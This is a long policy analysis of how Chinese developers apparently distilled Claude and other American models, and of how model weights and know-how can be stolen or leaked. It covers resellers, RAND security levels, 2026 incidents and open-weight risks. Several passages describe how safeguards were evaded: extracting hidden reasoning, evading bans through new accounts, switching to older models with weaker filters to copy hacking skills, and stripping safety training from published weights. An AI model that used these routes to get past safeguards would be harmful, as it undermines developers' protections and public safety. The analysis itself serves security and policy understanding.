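In a well-documented test in January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller Qwen models from Alibaba on the outputs of R1. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compares the results in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), using the competition mathematics problems in AIME and MATH and the hard science questions in GPQA.

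| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Small student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but got only a third of the GPQA questions right, where guessing among the four choices would get 25%. A small model seems to retain methods for solving a familiar type of problem much better than broad scientific knowledge. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their makers had in mind and worse elsewhere.

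Training on another model's outputs can make even a large student model worse. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that researchers have often seen a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly harm a student. The rival has to do its own research to work out which outputs to use and how to mix them with other data.

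The larger obstacle is reinforcement learning, which developers now use on a large scale to train their best models. The model attempts many problems, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Lambert notes that generating the attempts takes most of the computing power in this phase. A teacher model can give the student a better starting point, set it problems or score its attempts, but the student has to generate the attempts itself because it needs to learn from its own mistakes.

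Developers don't strictly need a teacher model's examples to start from either. In the same R1 project, DeepSeek trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it any reasoning examples. The method worked, but it was less efficient and the model's output was harder to read. A Chinese developer without access to American models could also pay Chinese experts to write out their reasoning, as American developers pay specialist data companies to do, though this would cost more and take longer.

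### Sixteen million exchanges

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its answer). It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

MiniMax wanted to copy Claude's ability to write software as an agent and to coordinate tools. Moonshot collected similar material, as well as material on data analysis, computer vision and building agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek concentrated on reasoning. It also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which would supply the scores for reinforcement learning, and asked it to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would satisfy Chinese censors.

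Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies got access through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

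Anthropic did not publish the number of tokens. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange, which gives roughly 160 to 410 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together. Epoch AI's estimate is lower, at perhaps 100 billion tokens for MiniMax alone, which is fewer than 8,000 per exchange. Both estimates probably overstate the amount of distinct text, because an agent usually resends the earlier conversation with every request.

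DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even the higher estimate is under 3% of a full training corpus. That estimate is still very large for fine-tuning. Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, used a fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens, and Epoch AI puts the amount needed to distil R1 at about 4 billion. Lambert concludes that MiniMax and Moonshot had enough to improve their models meaningfully, while DeepSeek's share would have made a negligible difference. But at his rate of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, which isn't far below Epoch AI's figure for R1. Lambert can still be right if DeepSeek's grading requests were much shorter than a coding session.

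### The accusations spread

Suspicion of DeepSeek began earlier. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. On February 12, 2026, eleven days before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI complained to the US House select committee on China and warned against China "appropriating and repackaging American innovation".

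The White House took up the complaint on April 23, when its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memorandum accusing actors based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He promised to share information with American developers and look for ways to hold the copiers accountable. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported that Kratsios conceded that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities, but objected that rivals could sell something similar for less and strip out the safety measures.

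*Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses from Claude. By September Anthropic had raised its count for Alibaba to over 151 million and was accusing seven Chinese developers. The table compares Anthropic's February figures with those in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

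| Developer | Exchanges counted in February | Exchanges counted in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
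| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count; accused of running a reseller through a shell company |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count; accused of buying transcripts from data vendors |

If Lambert's assumption also held for Alibaba, its exchanges with Claude would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, a tenth to a quarter of V3's training corpus. Alibaba also used some of these exchanges to get help designing and building its own training systems.

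On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese AI companies in a joint advisory. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They also said that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training cost left out the data it had obtained by distillation. They were less definite about Beijing's role, writing that the distillation campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

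OpenAI followed on September 30 with *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which described an operation, first seen in early July, to extract the reasoning that OpenAI's models normally hide. OpenAI linked part of the operation to Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, as Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

### What the accused companies and Beijing replied

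DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax hadn't responded when TechInformed covered the February accusations, and none of the six companies in the September advisory answered requests for comment. China's embassy in Washington responded instead. In the spring it said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, TechRadar reported, and in September its spokesman Liu Chang called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. China also threatened countermeasures that month if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

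Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, told the Global Times that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) gave a fuller reply in May, accusing Americans of a double standard. Stanford and Berkeley researchers built the early chatbots Alpaca and Vicuna from the outputs of OpenAI's models, and few people called it theft. The American company behind the coding tool Cursor built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and didn't say so until outsiders noticed. Anthropic itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

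The Cursor example is the weakest of these, because Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for anyone to download. The charge of hypocrisy still has some merit. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally distil one another's models. But none of this rebuts the factual accusation that Chinese companies used thousands of false accounts to get into services closed to them.

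Outsiders can't easily check the evidence for that accusation, because the American companies hold the logs. Anthropic says it identified the culprits from network addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. Anthropic had something to gain from the accusation, because it already supported chip export controls and argued in its February announcement that distillation strengthened the case for them. Still, three American developers and three government agencies have described broadly the same behaviour, and Toner, who criticises exaggerated accounts of distillation, says there is strong evidence that it happens.

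In September, Anthropic said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, shown the customers Claude's answers, and kept the exchanges for training. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thinks probably belonged to the Chinese military, believed he was using Kimi when he asked for an analysis of footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military sites. This should worry Beijing too, because a Chinese company's copying sent Chinese surveillance data to an American company. Anthropic said DeepSeek had also passed on working passwords for a Russian government database.

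### How much does copying help?

In her Senate testimony, Toner says distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers stay close behind. She thinks several other factors matter at least as much, including the skill of Chinese researchers and the theft of secrets by hackers and insiders. She also says nobody can tell from public information how large a role distillation plays.

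Epoch AI has examined whether distillation could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The evidence on distillation is patchy. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of how it was trained. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet human judges preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. The gap is much wider on some other benchmarks. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a developer get close to broad frontier ability with several times less computing power, which narrows a tenfold gap without closing it. The saving can be far greater for a single narrow skill.

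Lambert thinks distillation matters but wouldn't call it crucial to what Chinese developers achieve after the first phase of training. He thinks it appeals mainly as a substitute for chips. A company that can't buy enough of them can pay an American developer to generate its data, which is easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors.

*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) uses Anthropic's own numbers to question whether distillation is decisive. In February, DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges, yet it was among China's strongest developers. If distillation were decisive, MiniMax, which had far more exchanges, should have been well ahead. The September count, which shows DeepSeek collecting over 12 million exchanges in two weeks, weakens this argument but doesn't refute it. DeepSeek had released a preview of its V4 model in April, so exchanges from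 July can't have helped train that preview. However, Anthropic may have missed earlier exchanges, and DeepSeek could have been using other American models.

These estimates are hard to reconcile with the agencies' description of distillation as "the core" of Chinese development. The two sides may partly be describing different things, since a fine-tuning set can consist almost entirely of Claude's answers while a model's distinctive abilities come from other phases of its training. The agencies were also writing later, in September, when the traffic was many times what Toner, Lambert and Epoch AI had discussed in the spring.

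A model well behind the frontier can still be useful to an army. Cheung, in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, reviews dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. In one, members of a Chinese military unit distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarise computer code about as well as GPT-3.5 does. In another, Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police improved a model with answers from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022. Cheung also cites a test in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. A model could pick up such a mistake from chatbot text on the open web, so the test is at best suggestive evidence of distillation.

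The papers show that institutions tied to the military know and use the technique, but not that it has given China an important weapon. The experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and Cheung reasonably treats them as a minimum because journals publish slowly. But some of his evidence is irrelevant. He presents one paper as a way to avoid detection while distilling, but judging by its title, it is about planting hidden flaws in a model that several parties train together. He also calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese AI in his summary but "not decisive" in his conclusion, and the second description fits his evidence better.

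### How far behind would Chinese developers be without it?

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, put American models at least several months ahead and projected that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by acting on both distillation and China's access to chips. Anthropic wants those policies, and its forecast doesn't separate their effects.

Epoch AI's estimate can be converted very roughly into time. If distillation divides the computing power a developer needs by s, and the computing power behind leading models grows by a factor of g each year, distillation saves the developer log s / log g years. With a threefold saving in computing power and fourfold growth a year, that is about nine and a half months. If better training methods and more chips together amount to tenfold growth a year, the time saved falls to just under six months. These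 inputs are only illustrative, and the formula assumes that only computing power holds the developer back, but the results suggest that distillation could account for months of the capability lag, though probably not years.

Measuring the effect of distillation properly would require training the same student model twice, once on the teacher's outputs and once on the best data the developer could make for itself at the same cost. Anthropic reports that its own distillation experiments produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and agent work from fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected. However, it gives no scores, and a gain on a test does not directly show how many months of lag distillation removes. Lambert doubts that anyone could easily measure the effect as a time gap. In July Sokhansanj called for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study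 how much distillation contributes, and whether it improves dangerous capabilities in particular.

Anthropic says that in its own research, a model trained on another model's outputs became more capable in biology and hacking even when the exchanges contained little about either, because general reasoning carries over. The new model doesn't inherit the original's refusals. If other researchers confirm this, a developer can't stop rivals from copying a dangerous skill just by blocking questions about it.

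### Defences and their costs

Anthropic now makes suspicious customers prove their identity and bans those who fail. This stops casual resellers, but a well-funded company can come back under other names. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second set. A rival can also buy old conversations from a reseller or an app that kept them, without ever contacting the developer.

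Developers also hide the reasoning trace. Google stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning, probably to keep rivals from copying it, according to Lambert, and Claude now gives users a summary. This hurts outside researchers, since some early work on reasoning models used Gemini's traces. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported that rivals still found ways to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning.

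Those reports also bear on the law. In July Sokhansanj argued that distillation isn't theft under American law, because copyright doesn't cover a model's outputs and ordinary answers, available to anyone with an account, are hardly trade secrets. He said the case would be different if copiers obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence they had. By the end of September two companies had said that copiers were obtaining it. He also suggested prosecuting people who use false identities to get round a ban, which doesn't depend on whether copiers obtain hidden reasoning.

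To catch distillation, developers train classifiers, smaller models that detect patterns such as thousands of near-identical requests from linked accounts. The three agencies recommended that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers without telling them. Any classifier will sometimes flag an honest customer, and The Next Web objected that such a customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

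Anthropic had already tried something similar with Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with stricter safeguards, released on June 9. When Fable's classifiers flagged a request about hacking, biology, chemistry, distillation or building frontier models, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it. Anthropic had decided not to tell users when it limited their work on frontier models, and AI researchers objected that it was secretly downgrading them. Will Brown of the AI company Prime Intellect said it felt as though Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026).

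Within two days Anthropic apologised and made the intervention visible, but it kept the restriction. A hidden downgrade is harder for copiers to work around because they can't tell when it has been applied, but it is unacceptable to honest users for the same reason.

The restriction seems to have worked, at least in part. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* (Shen, 2026) reports a prediction by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution that Chinese developers might find it "nearly impossible" to use Fable to speed up their own work. Anthropic later said that Z.ai had tried to copy Fable's hacking skills and given up. The White House has claimed that Moonshot did distil Fable, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, whereas Anthropic says Moonshot's requests went overwhelmingly to its Opus models.

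Anthropic says that Z.ai's employees kept trying to copy hacking skills by switching to an older Claude model and to another American developer's best model, expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker. A copier blocked by one company can therefore turn to a competitor. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about distillation in the spring through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Competitors who agree on which customers to refuse risk breaking antitrust law, so Sokhansanj proposes a narrow legal exemption. Toner also favours sharing information, partly because it helps against other kinds of misuse, and warns that heavier restrictions could make American products less competitive.

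### Removing the teacher

A developer that withholds a model avoids most of these problems, because rivals can't collect the model's outputs. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil either version of Mythos. Founder Park predicted in April that Chinese developers would have difficulty getting such outputs. In May the Fudan article predicted that American measures against distillation might leave Chinese developers short of good synthetic data for a while, but might push them to innovate more for themselves in the longer term.

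The benefit of withholding a model lasts only until a comparable one goes on sale. Anthropic withheld Mythos for nine weeks before it released Fable 5, and MiniMax had previously switched to copying a new Claude model in less than a day. Safeguards kept Z.ai from copying Fable's hacking skills, but Z.ai found another developer's model to copy while it was preparing GLM-5.3, which it said in August had beaten Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic had no control over when another American developer would start selling a model good enough to copy.

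## How weights and know-how are stolen or leak

A rival that can't collect a model's outputs can still try to steal the model itself. Anthropic expects thieves to become more interested as it closes the easier routes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, says that identity checks and defences against distillation make it harder to use Claude without its safeguards, which makes a stolen copy more attractive. By the same reasoning, withholding a model altogether should make it more tempting to steal.

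Wider release also makes the weights easier to steal, mostly because serving more users takes more data centres, and each one that runs the model needs a copy of the weights. Extra users add little to the risk if the weights stay in the same few buildings.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gave developers and governments a common vocabulary for this problem. It draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways of getting at a model's weights, in nine categories. Four are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, defeating access controls, and bypassing them. The other five cover attacks specific to AI, interception of data, physical entry, tampering with suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against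 real organisations. Strong defences in one category don't make up for weak ones in another, so a well-guarded server is little help if somebody keeps a poorly guarded copy elsewhere.

RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough size of the attack | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
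| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | No number set |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | No number set |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Two |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence services on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Four |
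| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Eight |

The most capable states can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop. A developer below SL4 therefore cannot count on stopping such a state if it becomes a target.

At SL5, the developer keeps the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for copies in production use. Nobody enters the site unsupervised, even with authorisation. The developer mathematically verifies key hardware, and it makes its own software and equipment or buys them from extremely reliable suppliers. Breakdowns last longer because engineers may not connect outside devices to the isolated network to fix faults. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The first revision of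 an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since begun to turn the level into requirements for data centres.

The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a developer must cut the number of people authorised to access the weights to the low tens. These disagreements make the levels a rough guide. RAND also warns that the public never hears of most advanced state operations, so a lack of known thefts is weak evidence that none has happened.

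### How each route grows with release

The table gives a rough judgement of how the main routes respond to wider release.

| Route | More users | More places storing the weights | A more valuable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside intrusion | Slightly more likely | More likely | More likely |
| Insiders | Little change | More likely if more staff handle the weights | More likely |
| Partners and suppliers | More likely if access runs through them | More likely if they hold copies | More likely |
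| Accidental publication | Slightly more likely, as the developer ships more software | Little change | Little change |
| Staff who change jobs | Little change | Little change | More likely, as competitors offer more |
| Published research | Little change | Little change | Often less likely, as developers keep their best methods back |

Having more users raises the risk of outside intrusion a little, because some AI-specific attacks start from an ordinary account. An attacker might, for example, write a prompt that makes the developer's server run hostile code. The number of copies of the weights matters more. Suppose a developer stores the weights at ten sites, each with a 1% chance per year of losing them to an intruder. If the sites fail independently, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. In practice, one badly run site could account for most of the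 risk. Anthropic expects its exposure to grow as it adds computing power from several providers whose security isn't equally mature. A speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Security* said that developers sometimes still keep weights outside data centres, on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although he expected this to become rarer.

Restricting access to a model doesn't always reduce the number of copies of its weights. Claude Mythos 5 is available only by invitation, but the public model Claude Fable 5 has the same weights and differs in the classifiers that block dangerous requests. Someone who stole Fable's weights would have Mythos 5, because the classifiers are separate from the weights and the thief wouldn't have to run them. The restriction limits what customers can do, but the weights are still in every data centre that serves Fable.

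The large size of the weights makes them harder to steal. RAND expected frontier models to take up terabytes, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems. At ten megabits per second, a two-terabyte file would take about eighteen and a half days to copy out, which gives the developer time to notice. But RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, because some thought they would do little good and badly disrupt legitimate work.

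Partners who hold copies of a model's weights have a worse record on leaks than partners who only send requests to the model. RAND counts one certain and one arguable case where one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The certain case is Meta's LLaMA, and the arguable one is a model from the French company Mistral that leaked in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy. In both cases the developer had deliberately given the weights to somebody outside the company.

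### What Anthropic says it can and can't stop

Anthropic's current protections for its model weights, the ASL-3 Security Standard, are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and states that attack through chains of previously unknown software flaws from the standard's scope, and said that no frontier developer can yet stop either group. Its competitors may disagree with that judgement of their security.

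The standard resembles RAND's SL3, except that SL3 is also supposed to cover insiders. According to the changelog of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic widened the exception for insiders in May 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). The exception had covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the change extended it to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

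Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It had previously promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. It now argues that some of the old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives RAND-level security as an example. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the new version names SL4 and recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic has a point, since a developer that slowed down alone to reach SL4 might lose the lead to a less secure competitor. But if every developer waits for the others, foreign intelligence services can keep targeting developers with inadequate security.

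The August report lists ten controls on the weights, including approval by two people before anyone gets access, physical security keys, and hourly logins for staff with powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten without showing which six. This is a sensible precaution against attackers, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge how well the controls work.

### What got out in 2026

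On March 31, 2026, the security researcher Chaofan Shou found that Anthropic had accidentally published the source code of its coding assistant, Claude Code. A file in a routine software update let anyone reconstruct nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of code, according to The Hacker News (2026). InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reported that people copied the whole codebase to public repositories within hours. Anthropic blamed human error and said the leak exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. The code was for the program that runs on users' computers and sends requests to Claude, so the leak didn't include the model's weights. Competitors could still learn from the code how Anthropic gets a model to plan, use tools and work through a long task.

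The next case involved Mythos Preview, the first restricted version of the model, which a group on the chat platform Discord reportedly used without authorisation. Anthropic has described a breach that may be the same one. In April an outsider told the company that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key. The key worked for several weeks and, for about two of those weeks, gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning this. The contractors took no weights or customer data and didn't get into the company's core networks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

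Anthropic had chosen Glasswing's members by name, but the contractors got access through a supplier's platform. About 50,000 people had access to Claude models through such platforms, and only the suppliers had vetted them. Anthropic conceded that before April a malicious actor could probably have got a job at one of these suppliers. A foreign intelligence service would find getting such a job much easier than breaking into a data centre, although it would be able to use a model without obtaining a copy.

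In a disputed report, Semafor said that a group linked to China had also gained access to Mythos. If so, the group could have used the model and saved its answers, perhaps for distillation, but this access wouldn't have given it the weights.

In October, researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. They said the agents had reached salary records and internal messages, as eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules for reporting flaws, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards. Even if the weights were never in danger,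 a company's internal messages hold some of its know-how.

On October 9 police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty, and the accusation doesn't establish that anything was recorded or passed on. A recording device could capture plans discussed in the room, but it couldn't copy terabytes of weights.

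In every case except the disputed one, the company said or indicated that its weights had not been stolen or leaked. Most of these assurances come from the companies, which know their own systems best but also have the most to lose from admitting a theft. The causes were mistakes, suppliers and alleged insiders, and none of the cases depended on how many customers a model had.

### Why know-how is harder to protect

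*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework from weights to know-how. A developer can keep the weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods also exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. Some important methods are short enough to explain in a conversation. Experts at the study's workshop pointed out that the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design today's language models are based on, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

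The researchers list 44 ways of acquiring such know-how, including six that weren't in the earlier study of weights. The additions include exploiting former employees, asking casual questions that get staff to reveal too much, and looking over someone's shoulder. The 20 experts they consulted thought that even the weakest attackers could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

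Stolen know-how is less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the thief still needs chips, data and engineers to build a model. But it may improve every later model the thief builds, and a thief can learn some of it from the weights themselves. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the computing power needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, in a year. A rival that obtained a year's worth of this progress could match a model's performance with a little over a third of the computing power.

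A developer can try to ensure that nobody knows the whole recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing sensitive research into compartments, loosely at first and more strictly as the expected attackers become more capable. Against leading intelligence services, they would restrict staff's foreign travel and remote work and plant false information to trace leaks. Against the very top operations, they would add on-site living quarters and bar anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. These measures would slow research, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

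None of these measures stops people from changing jobs. An engineer who joins a competitor can bring useful knowledge, including of what failed, without taking any files. California, where many leading American developers are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that forbid staff to join a competitor. Publication passes on know-how more completely and to everyone at once. In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published a paper describing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that a rival with early knowledge of this technique could have used it to improve every language model it trained.

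### From o1 to R1

Rivals can also learn a great deal just from knowing that a product exists. OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 on September 12, 2024. It said that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason before answering, and that results improved with more training and more time spent reasoning. OpenAI withheld the detailed method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek nevertheless previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later, on November 20, and released R1 on January 20, 2025.

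The length of the interval depends on where it starts. R1 came out 130 days after the o1 preview, but only 46 days after the full version of o1, which OpenAI released on December 5. It came out about fourteen months after Reuters reported, in November 2023, that OpenAI had a project called Q* that could solve simple mathematics problems.

DeepSeek didn't need to steal anything to learn that reasoning models were worth building. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the idea of a reasoning model as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI previewed o1, DeepSeek had already published its own reinforcement learning technique, which it later used for R1. It then learned from OpenAI's announcement that spending heavily on this kind of training could be worthwhile.

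Hiring from OpenAI probably mattered less. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his researchers were mostly recent graduates and young people from leading Chinese universities. Some of DeepSeek's speed may have come from distillation, although R1-Zero showed that the company could train a reasoning model without examples from a teacher model.

DeepSeek took four months to catch up, but that doesn't show how much time OpenAI's announcement saved it. DeepSeek could show a preview after ten weeks, so it may have begun before the announcement. It also had the chips to act on what it learned. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that it had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Its $5.6 million figure covered only the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1. The same announcement would have been much less useful to a laboratory without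 those chips. Once DeepSeek published its account of how it had trained R1, later developers no longer had to guess at the method.

### Withheld models as targets

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions, held from 2020 to 2024, of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as the United States, China and leading technology companies. Theft of weights or secret methods was one of the most common events, and rival teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time. The evidence is the recollections of the people who ran the games, and players who steal risk neither prison nor war. Still, informed players repeatedly chose theft, and real governments have sought to steal other technologies.

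Theft also weakens the patent-race argument that a large lead will discourage a rival. A follower that can steal the leader's work has a reason to stay in the race however far behind it is.

A restricted release binds only customers who accept the developer's terms. A foreign intelligence service can instead try to steal a model that its own country's companies can't rent, and an announcement helps it choose a target. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and said it had no current plans to release it externally (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Foreign planners thus learned that Anthropic had a stronger model and that they couldn't expect to buy access to it.

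How much news of a model helps a thief depends on the thief. A major intelligence service probably watches every leading developer already. But even the most capable states run only a handful of operations at the highest level RAND defines, so news of a particular model could make its developer a higher priority. Keeping quiet might avoid this, but it would bring the other problems with secrecy that Kokotajlo describes, and it would do little against a service that already has a source inside the developer.

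Withholding a model makes it easier to protect. With no customers to serve, the developer can keep fewer copies and could in principle cut them off from the internet. It gives up some of that protection when its own staff start using the model for everyday work. Claude already writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its production systems, and a model used that way can't be kept isolated.

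## What publishing the weights gives away

Once a developer publishes a model's weights on a public site such as Hugging Face, a foreign defence ministry doesn't need to steal them, because it can download the same file as a hospital or a ransomware gang.

### What the developer can no longer do

A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the model or monitor its users. It can release a safer version but can't make anyone install it. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a popular open model can therefore persist in each product built on it until the product's maker chooses to update. The developer also can't ensure that the model's text and images are labeled as AI-made, and the lack of a label would help a state that wanted to spread propaganda unnoticed.

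A published model comes without the developer's outer filters. It keeps its safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests, but users can remove that training, often with little effort. Some weaken it by accident while adapting the model to ordinary work. Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can remove the safeguards and post the altered copy for people who couldn't do it themselves. Running and altering the largest models still takes a lot of computing power, so they expect the danger from frontier open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

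The safeguards may not be very strong to begin with. Z.ai published the weights of its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it soon afterwards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious requests but never refused in ten tasks that asked it to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw.

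### Marginal risk depends on who downloads the model

The case for or against publishing a model depends heavily on its marginal risk. Zhang, following a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, defines this as how much risk the model adds beyond what people could already create. Marginal risk varies by attacker, because some can already do much more than others.

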